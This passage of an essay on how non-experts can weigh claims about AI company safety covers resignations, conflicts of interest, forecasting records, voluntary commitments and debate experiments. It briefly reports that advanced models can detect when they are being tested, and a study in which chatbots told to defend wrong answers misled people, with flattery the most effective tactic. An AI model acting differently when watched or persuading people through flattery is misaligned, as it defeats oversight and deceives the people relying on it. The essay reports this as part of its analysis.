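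The probability of the disaster rises only from 20% to 26%. If the danger is real, 6.4% of researchers would resign in this way, compared with 4.6% if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Even a perfect lie detector could not raise the legislator's estimate above 27%, because so many sincere researchers would be wrong.

A speaker's sincerity is much stronger evidence for a claim when they saw what happened. Suppose an engineer on the testing team says that testing stopped after a week. If it did, 95% of the team would believe so, and if it didn't, only 2% would. A legislator who first thought the claim 20% likely to be true, and then became certain that the engineer was sincere, would now think it 92% likely. So it makes sense to ask a researcher who has given up a great deal what they witnessed, as well as what they fear.

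### Experts who change sides

An expert who changes sides has often given something up too, such as a reputation or the approval of colleagues. Bennington (2020) argues in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* that a conversion can add weight to an expert's testimony if the change appears to rest on evidence and the expert shows no sign of cognitive bias. Bennington argues that this is sometimes true even when the expert is moving away from the consensus.

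Bennington's example of a conversion that probably counts is that of Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted climate change. After leading his own study of the temperature records, Muller accepted that the world was warming and that humans were the main cause. Novices could not check his analysis, but they could see that he had done one and that it contradicted his earlier view.

Bennington contrasts him with Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who has suggested that an alien spacecraft may be in the solar system. Loeb has risked his reputation and endured much criticism, which might mean he has strong evidence. But he has also become famous, and Bennington thinks a desire for attention could explain his willingness to suffer. A sacrifice is less impressive if the person also gained from it.

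News coverage makes conversions harder to weigh. A researcher who leaves an AI company in alarm makes headlines, but a longtime critic who joins one may get much less attention, even though that is also a conversion and usually pays better. Many people who resign over safety took the job because they already thought AI was dangerous, so they may have changed their minds about the company but not about the danger.

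### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the post had over 115 million views by the next day. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that he also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead without acting responsibly, and said he was leaving the industry.

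Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months. He told Mills that employees' equity vests only after six, so he left with none. Like Loeb, he received enormous attention, but he could have issued the same warning two months later and had both the attention and the equity. Mills gives no figure for what he lost, but the sacrifice makes it difficult to argue that he was trying to raise Anthropic's valuation. He also still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which would probably lose value if legislators responded by restricting AI development.

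So Coxon was very probably sincere. How much that matters depends on which of his claims is in question. His first claim is about what AI developers believe, and sincere testimony from developers is direct evidence of that. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that it could happen in the next few years (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). These posts make it hard to maintain that nobody at these companies believes this, but so few cannot show how common the belief is across the industry. Whether they add weight to Coxon's warning depends on how independently Hubinger and Marks formed their views.

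Coxon had worked with advanced models, and his statement that they can now detect when they are being tested is an observation. But his prediction that such models will kill everyone by 2030 is a forecast about unprecedented events, much like the one in the numerical example, and his sacrifice is only weak evidence for it.

His accusation that companies are acting irresponsibly needs the most care. Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. This concession is unusually credible because it weakened his own case. He had just given up a fortune to sound the alarm, and had every reason to reveal a scandal if he knew of one. But four months is a short time to find one, and his statement doesn't guarantee that none exists.

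Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also said in his reply that Anthropic had no plan yet. This admission is more useful to a legislator than his agreement, because he still worked at Anthropic, was in a position to know, and was saying something that reflected badly on his employer. He probably risked fairly little, and less than an employee who contradicts the boss, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon told CNN that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed.

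One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, was unimpressed by Coxon and said that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker was right to want strong evidence for an extreme claim. But if extreme predictions damage a person's standing with legislators, a speaker's willingness to make one anyway is a reason to think they mean it. The lawmaker could reasonably have believed that Coxon was both honest and mistaken.

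### Warnings before a share listing

Four days after Coxon's post, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported that Amodei had called for AI development to slow down. He believed that even an extra year or two, if spent on alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

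On October 5, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, sent a letter accusing Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" to AI. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno cited Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Moreno could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He wanted Amodei to say more about how AI could defend the country.

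Moreno asks a fair question about motives in his letter, but the two positions he contrasts are compatible. Someone who sees a 25% chance of disaster also sees a 75% chance of avoiding it, in which case the shares could do very well. A person may also think that others will build a dangerous technology anyway and that a careful company should be among them. That belief is convenient for anyone who runs an AI company, but it could still be true.

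It is hard to say whether the warnings served Amodei's interests, because they could have moved the share price in either direction. Investors might have concluded that a technology able to end humanity must also be able to make a lot of money. Or they might have expected tighter regulation, and Anthropic's prospectus listed government action as a risk. Moreno mentioned a possible valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue. At that valuation, a 1% fall would cost shareholders nearly $20 billion.

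Statements in the prospectus are weaker evidence of sincerity than remarks on television, because American law requires companies to disclose material risks when they sell shares. Amodei did not have to tell CNN that he largely agreed with a researcher who had just resigned in protest. If chief executives followed Moreno's advice and emphasized the benefits before a listing, investors would learn less from them, because every company does that.

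Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest another motive, that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. A coordinated slowdown would be cheaper than a race. But in November, ABC News (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. This doesn't fit well with a company looking for an excuse to save money. It doesn't prove hypocrisy either, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do so alone.

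Anthropic's response to concrete regulatory proposals is better evidence of its motives. Li Dan's Chinese-language article *共和党斥AI危险论* reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal alleged in October, citing press reports, that the White House had drafted a mandatory 60-day government evaluation of advanced models. The senators said it became voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. If the allegation is true, Anthropic opposed roughly the kind of binding rule that its warnings seem to support. It may have had a good objection to that particular draft, which a legislator could ask to see.

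Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. As of early December, people still disagree about the danger Amodei warned of, so nobody can settle whether his warnings were alarmist.

### What interest predicts on each side

Companies are not the only ones with interests, and their critics' interests can be just as predictable.

| Speaker | What interest predicts | What would go against it |
|---|---|---|
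| Company executive | Assurances about the company's own models | Admitting a specific failure in a model on sale |
| Employee who owns shares | Silence, or support for the company | Revealing a failure that outsiders had not noticed |
| Former employee turned critic | Blame for the old employer | Crediting the employer with good practice |
| Rival company | Doubts about the competitor | Defending the competitor |
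| Campaign group | Alarm | Reporting that a company kept its promise |

Rivals can gain from criticising a company, as a dispute in November shows. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against handing society over to AI or losing human control. Amodei denied wanting anything of the kind, calling the idea "absurd". BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) describes rival technology leaders as pushing back against him. The dispute took place within a week of Anthropic's listing, when its competitors had an obvious reason to make it look sinister, so their criticism is little evidence about what Amodei thinks. His denial is also little evidence, since he would have issued one either way. The Straits Times noted that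 he had not addressed his previous remarks on the topic, so a reader should look those up.

Campaigners and safety researchers seldom stand to make millions, but their funding and influence depend on people taking AI risk seriously. Goldman warns that members of a research community can share a bias, such as a habit of exaggerating their evidence, especially to outsiders, to improve their chances of funding. He did not have AI in mind, but his warning applies equally to people who study AI risk and people who sell AI.

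Politicians are under pressure too. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a political group that has spent tens of millions of dollars and campaigned against candidates who favor stricter AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife originally promised it $50 million, though he has reportedly withdrawn his support. Candidates who call for tougher rules may therefore face well-funded opposition, while those who ignore the danger may lose worried voters.

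### When a company publishes bad news about itself

AI companies sometimes publish unfavorable findings about their own models. OpenAI made a similar admission when it described the limits of its monitoring in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, and critics could quote it against the company. Such admissions are generally credible, for the same reason that an unfavorable report on a cancer drug is more convincing when the manufacturer paid for it.

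Publishing bad news can also benefit a company. A reputation for candor helps it recruit researchers and makes its other statements more believable. If a flaw was likely to leak anyway, publishing first lets the company choose the wording, and a customer who was warned about a problem may find it harder to sue. Some alarming findings also serve as advertising, since a model that could break into a bank's computers sounds very capable. A company may also hope that evidence of danger will lead to rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

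None of this makes the findings false, but it does mean that an admission about one flaw is poor evidence that the company has disclosed the others. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A company could publish three embarrassing findings, withhold a fourth, and still look open. An admission is most impressive when it concerns a model that customers are using, is specific enough for others to check, and reveals a problem that outsiders would probably not have found themselves.

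### If everyone has an interest

Even if everybody in these disputes has an interest, the interests may not cancel out. Goldman accepts that both experts are often compromised, but he thinks a novice may still use a clear difference between them. To find such a difference, it helps to ask how large each interest is, how directly it depends on the disputed claim, and whether anyone can check that it exists.

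The size of a speaker's stake depends partly on how much money is involved, but also on how much that money matters to the speaker. A watchdog group's donations are trivial beside a valuation of $2 trillion, but they may be all the group has. The drug research also suggests that the size of the stake matters. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those that companies funded with others.

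An interest is direct if the speaker gains when people believe the claim in dispute. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch date has a direct interest in denying that the company cut testing short. A professor who receives research money from the same company has a weaker interest, because the grant will probably continue whoever is right about the testing.

Anyone with access to the paperwork can confirm some interests, such as a vesting date or a consulting contract. An accusation like "she wants attention" can't be refuted, and it could be made against anybody who speaks in public. Critics have explained Amodei's warnings as self-interest, but they could have said the same if he had called AI perfectly safe. A motive that fits whatever a person says has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it isn't evidence either way. Someone who makes such an accusation should be able to name something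 the speaker would not have said if they had that motive.

A speaker's interests matter less when a novice can check the claim directly. The Midas Project presumably likes to catch companies breaking their promises, but anyone could read the table behind its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. A novice has more reason to discount OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because outsiders could not easily check it and it might spare the company a fine.

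## Check track records

A speaker's interests can suggest which way they are likely to lean, but a track record can show how often they turn out to be right, which is why Goldman values it so highly. Novices can use a track record even when they can't judge an expert's latest claim, because older claims have had time to become exoteric, meaning that non-experts can check them. For example, a novice can't now judge a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there at the time will be able to see whether it was right.

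Non-experts can sometimes test advice they can't assess by seeing whether it works. The owner of a broken air conditioner may not be able to judge a technician's recommended repair, but will soon know whether it cooled the room. Goldman adds that many such questions have a huge number of possible answers, so a correct one is unlikely to be a lucky guess. For example, a doctor has to pick one medicine out of tens of thousands. A novice who has verified one expert in this way also has some reason to trust the people that expert trained or recommends.

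Some novices, such as jurors hearing an expert witness, can't look up how often the expert has been right. Track records are easier to check in disputes about AI companies, because executives and critics make many of their predictions and promises in public. But many of these have only two possible outcomes, such as whether a company will meet a deadline, so people who guess will often be right.

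### Scoring forecasts

The usual way to score forecasts is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the probability the source gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average. Suppose a campaigner gave an 80% chance that a company would miss a deadline, 30% that it would suffer a leak and 60% that someone would sue it, and only the first of these happened:

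((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²) ÷ 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.16

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains that the score has two components, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely a source's confidence matches how often it is right, so events it calls 80% likely should happen about 80% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If one product launch in ten runs late, a forecaster who gives every launch a 10% chance of running late is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict which launches will be late.

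Scores are comparable only if the sources answered similar questions, because anyone can score well by forecasting things that are almost certain. A score also means little if it is based on only a few forecasts.

Suppose a legislator wants to know whether a commentator on AI companies is right 70% of the time or is only tossing a coin. A right answer is 1.4 times as likely from the skilled commentator (70% against 50%), and a wrong answer is 0.6 times as likely (30% against 50%). Multiplying these together for every answer gives the likelihood ratio:

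- seven right out of ten: 1.4⁷ × 0.6³ ≈ 2.3
- seventy right out of a hundred: 1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰ ≈ 3,700

If the legislator first thought there was a 20% chance that the commentator had this skill, the shorter record would raise it to 36% and the longer one to 99.9%. But hardly anyone has made a hundred checkable predictions about safety at AI companies, and short records can easily be luck. About one person in six who guesses by tossing a coin gets at least seven out of ten right. Among 20 commentators who know nothing, three or four will probably have a record that good, and television producers are more likely to invite them than the rest.

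### Lucky starts

A short track record can mislead even people who know exactly how everyone has done. Huang's *Track Records* describes a computer model in which scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some more carelessly than others. They also see how well everyone has predicted the tosses so far and move their beliefs toward those of the scientists with the best records.

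This made the scientists less accurate on average than when they used only their own tosses. After a few rounds, the best records belong largely to people who have been lucky, and the others copy them, which spreads their errors. By the time the records are long enough to be informative, everyone believes much the same thing, so their predictions are too similar to show who is best. The scientists whom others consulted most were also less likely to be the accurate ones.

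Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st toss to consult anyone, and less when half of them chose whom to consult at random.

Huang models scientists who collect their own evidence, not novices, but a novice who trusts the most admired scientists will adopt their mistakes. The model is also very simple, and Huang acknowledges that a similar model by Bruner and Holman had more optimistic results, partly because its scientists learned slowly whom to consult. Huang's model is therefore a better argument against relying on short track records than against relying on track records in general. Someone who became famous for one correct prediction about AI may deserve the fame, but a legislator should ask what else they predicted.

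### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One of the best records of forecasts about AI comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in relevant fields or superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate entrants in earlier forecasting competitions (Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

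Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three rows are benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
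| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts predicted all four results better. If each group were a single forecaster and the four results were independent tests, the likelihood ratio in the experts' favor would be about 65. But all four results depend largely on how quickly AI was improving, and anyone who got that wrong would probably have missed them all. If the four results count as one test, the ratio is between 2 and 4.

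The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, but the experts did worse on green technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts expect a lot from the technology they study, which helped their forecasts about AI but hurt their forecasts about hydrogen.

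Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. However, the typical individual forecaster did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The institute had also hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters take a particular view of long-run dangers. The groups disagreed widely about those dangers. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In a later project with 22 people, the Forecasting Research Institute found an even wider gap. Experts who were concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%, and skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

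*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 essay, favored the superforecasters' lower estimates of catastrophic risk, partly because of such forecasters' past performance, though it called that evidence "scant". The 2025 results don't add to that evidence, because participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk. Nobody can yet use these records to decide who is right about extinction. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

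### Newer forecasts from the expert panel

Since June 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median member expected much slower progress than the leaders of the top AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

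The panel has already been too cautious at least once. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The result is less dramatic because the benchmark had only 15 problems, according to a note beneath the post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

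In a survey that began on April 20, 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that would take a human expert 3.4 hours. The record was then 1.5 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR announced that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

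Executives at AI companies have an obvious interest in predicting rapid progress, so the panel had good reason to discount their predictions. But in both cases, AI progressed faster than the panel expected. It's too early to tell whether the executives are right, because most of the period their predictions cover has yet to pass.

The panel's forecasts about mathematics are harder to score. They concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which mathematicians had solved only one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An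 Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

Yet a low forecast for 2027 will probably earn a good score. A solution counts only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognizes it, and under its rules the institute must wait at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped to run the panel, noticed this and gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Other forecasters gave low numbers because they thought AI was nowhere near good enough. Readers can tell these forecasters from Mayland by their written reasons, but not by their scores for 2027.

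Mayland also had to decide how far to trust an interested party. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might manage it within a year and a half. A skeptical expert on the panel instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Hassabis had more reason to exaggerate, but his prediction was much closer than the president's. OpenAI solved Navier-Stokes, reportedly the problem Hassabis had in mind, about two months after the year and a half ended, so he was wrong about the date and perhaps about the company. However, a single prediction is a very short track record.

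### Promises to the White House

Forecasts test what a speaker knows, but most disputes about safety practices are more about whether the speaker does what they say, which readers can test by checking past promises. A company also has more control over its own conduct than over the events it forecasts, so a broken promise needs more explanation than a bad forecast.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on safety, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 items and scores each company on the evidence for them in what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest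 with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had joined a year after the first companies. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to publicize it. Some high scores were equally uninformative. Most companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they had no models that generated either.

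Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a helpful step even if the company was doing something else that contradicted it. They ignored leaks and news reports, so Vox's story about OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, could not have lowered OpenAI's score. The scores are therefore a better guide to what companies disclose than to what they do.

A kept promise isn't always a sign of reliability either. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. A promise is a better test when keeping it is expensive and nobody would notice for a while if the company broke it.

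### Four disputed promises

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that the team had never come close to receiving 20%. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, replied that he agreed the company had a lot more to do. In August 2024, he said OpenAI was committed to spending at least 20% of its computing resources on safety efforts across the company.

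The later promise differs from the first because "safety efforts" can cover much more than one team's research. Outsiders can't check either promise without figures for how OpenAI uses its computers. OpenAI could also point out that the four years don't end until July 2027, although the team no longer exists.

Google had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports on significant new models when it released them. In March 2025 it let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did not publish a model card, its version of a system card, until the middle of April. Google said the March version was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking the commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks. Anyone can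 verify the delay of about three weeks, but it broke a promise only if an experimental version that the public can use counts as a release.

In its first safety framework, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It revised the framework several times, and in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that pausing would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on, and it promised to publish regular reports on risk. Anthropic made the change openly, and its argument may be correct. But rivals were already competing with it when it made the original promise, and anyone who had relied on that promise could no longer do so.

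xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, simply missed a deadline. In Seoul, it and 15 other companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and said it would finish a revised version within three months. May passed without one and without a public explanation from the company, and the framework appeared in August. Some other companies took longer still. By the end of 2025, only twelve companies had published frameworks, though more than 16 had by then signed up.

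Marking each of these promises only "kept" or "broken" would lose most of the useful information. A better record would separate promises that a company kept late, changed openly before they fell due, or made in terms that outsiders cannot check. xAI's promise is the clearest case of lateness, and Anthropic's is the clearest case of open change. Such a record is most useful for judging the next promise of the same kind, and much less useful for judging whether a model is dangerous, because a company that keeps its promises on time can still be wrong about the danger.

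### Ways to misread a record

Many predictions are too vague to score, like the resigning engineer's warning that someone would get hurt. A novice should write down what would count as a failure before looking at what happened, or leave the prediction out.

Even professionals find this difficult. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel whether AI progress would be slow, moderate or rapid, it had members predict what the panel would say in 2030, which is different from asking how likely each outcome is. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of the results after critics pointed out the problem.

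People also tend to remember a bold prediction that came true and forget the ten that didn't, which the person who made them is unlikely to mention. Critics do the opposite, and can make almost anyone look foolish by listing three mistakes. Huang notes that experts may also prefer to share their more controversial beliefs, because the public is less interested in the settled ones. An expert who is nearly always right in their research could therefore look unreliable in public. A reader can correct for this by choosing a period or a document in advance, such as everything an executive told a legislature in 2024, and scoring every checkable claim in it.

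Sometimes a predicted harm doesn't happen because people acted on the warning. Programmers spent years repairing software that might have failed on January 1, 2000. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs were the reason. If an engineer warns that a safeguard will fail and the company replaces it, the lack of an accident doesn't count against the engineer. But critics can't take credit for every disaster that didn't happen, so a non-expert can look for evidence that someone acted on the warning and compare the results with what happened at companies that ignored it.

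Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so a list of such predictions will contain only failures, however great the danger is. A failed prediction can still count against someone who said extinction was nearly certain by a date that has passed, but it is weak evidence against someone who gave it a 10% chance.

A good record in one field may not carry over to another. Superforecasters earned their name mostly on questions about world politics, and they gave AI only a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

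The same caution applies to AI forecasters. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that these systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, which makes good forecasts much cheaper and quicker to get. He thinks no one knows yet how far this success extends to other kinds of question, such as how one event would change the chances of another. Legislators mostly need answers to questions of that kind, because they want to know what a bill would change.

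A good track record on one subject can be weak evidence of good judgment on another, even within a single company. An engineer who correctly predicted three delayed launches probably understands the company's schedule, but those predictions are little evidence that the engineer can judge whether its next model could help someone attack a power grid.

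## Read the arguments without being able to judge them all

Many people who speak up about an AI company have no track record to check. An engineer who resigns may never have spoken publicly before. Non-experts then have to learn what they can from the arguments themselves, even though they can't judge many of the claims in them.

### Direct and indirect justification

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can give a listener good grounds for believing its conclusion. In direct justification, the listener has good grounds for believing the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. Suppose the engineer argues that the company promised a month of testing, that its logs end after a week, and that it therefore broke its promise. Anyone who has read the promise and the logs can accept this argument without trusting the engineer.

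Suppose the engineer adds that a week was too short because the most dangerous attacks usually take longer to find. A legislator can't tell whether this is true, but may notice that the company's spokesperson has no reply to it, while the engineer has a reply to everything the spokesperson says. Goldman thinks the legislator can infer that the engineer probably knows more, and is therefore more likely to be right. He calls this indirect justification. The legislator is looking for the best explanation of how the two people argued, which may be that the engineer knows more.

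Goldman calls the engineer's advantage dialectical superiority, which means answering an opponent's points when the opponent does not answer yours. He distinguishes this from greater debating skill. He gives a little weight to quick, smooth replies because the speaker may have already thought about the objections, but he warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can reply that way too.

Coaching can also help a speaker imitate dialectical superiority. A novice can see that someone has replied but not whether the reply is any good, so a professional who always has something plausible to say may look just like an expert who is right. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that demeanor is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot for it, as they do in lawsuits. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, cites the philosopher Alexander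 Guerrero for a similar point. In his broader case against novices' use of such cues, Levy argues that well-prepared debaters should outshine genuine experts "every single time", unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

This objection matters in disputes about AI companies because the two sides often have very different resources. A large company employs people to answer criticism, while a former employee may be working alone and may have promised to keep the relevant facts confidential. So if the company has an answer to everything, that is only weak evidence in its favor. Repeated failure to answer a specific charge is stronger evidence against it, since a company with a good answer would usually have the staff and the motive to give it. Such silence still isn't conclusive, because the company's lawyers may have told it to say nothing.

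### What sways people who can't follow the evidence

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which scientists disagreed about whether a chemical had made the plaintiff ill. The researchers varied the credentials of the plaintiff's expert and how technical his testimony was. Impressive credentials made him more persuasive when his testimony was highly technical, but not when he used simpler language.

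The jurors had some reason to rely on credentials, which are some evidence of knowledge. But the result suggests that an expert with excellent credentials and a weak argument may benefit from being hard to follow. A legislator who can't follow an expert's argument should ask for a plainer explanation before relying on the expert's credentials.

Listeners also use confidence as a shortcut for judging knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) asked people to compare two financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate, well-calibrated estimates, and the other gave more extreme, overconfident ones. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, apparently because they took extreme estimates as a sign of knowledge. This would be reasonable if people were confident only when they knew a lot.

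Listeners can judge a speaker's confidence better once they learn that the speaker made a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, found that mock jurors at first believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one. After learning that both had been wrong about a detail, they preferred the witness who had been unsure of that detail. Tenney and other colleagues found in 2019 that overconfident people suffered less for it if they had shown their confidence through their manner rather than in words, perhaps because they could deny having been sure. So it helps to ask an executive who sounds certain for a probability, and to write down the answer.

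This correction depends on someone discovering the mistake. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot instructed to defend a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 48%.

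Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. In the first experiment, participants who got feedback could tell roughly how often the chatbot had been wrong, but not whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. People who follow a dispute about an AI company are usually in a worse position, because they may not learn who was right for years, if ever.

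### Judging a debate between better-informed speakers

Participants in that study heard from only one adviser at a time. Several other experiments have tested whether it helps to hear an opponent as well. AI researchers are interested because they hope people could supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors by having the systems debate each other.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited mostly competitive debaters from New York University to argue over questions about science-fiction stories, with one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they could question only one expert, who had a 50% chance of defending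 the right answer. When that single expert defended the wrong answer, the judge was fooled 40% of the time.

In a quarter of the debates the judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In 38%, they had overlooked a clear argument for the right answer. In 46%, the debater defending the right answer had failed to use important evidence, so someone who is right can still argue poorly.

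In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning one adviser and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but a more persuasive lone adviser made it less accurate.

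Verified quotations seem to have mattered a great deal. AI judges became less accurate when the debaters could only make arguments, and did best when shown quotations and no arguments. Khan and colleagues explain that a debater who doesn't have to quote the text can invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

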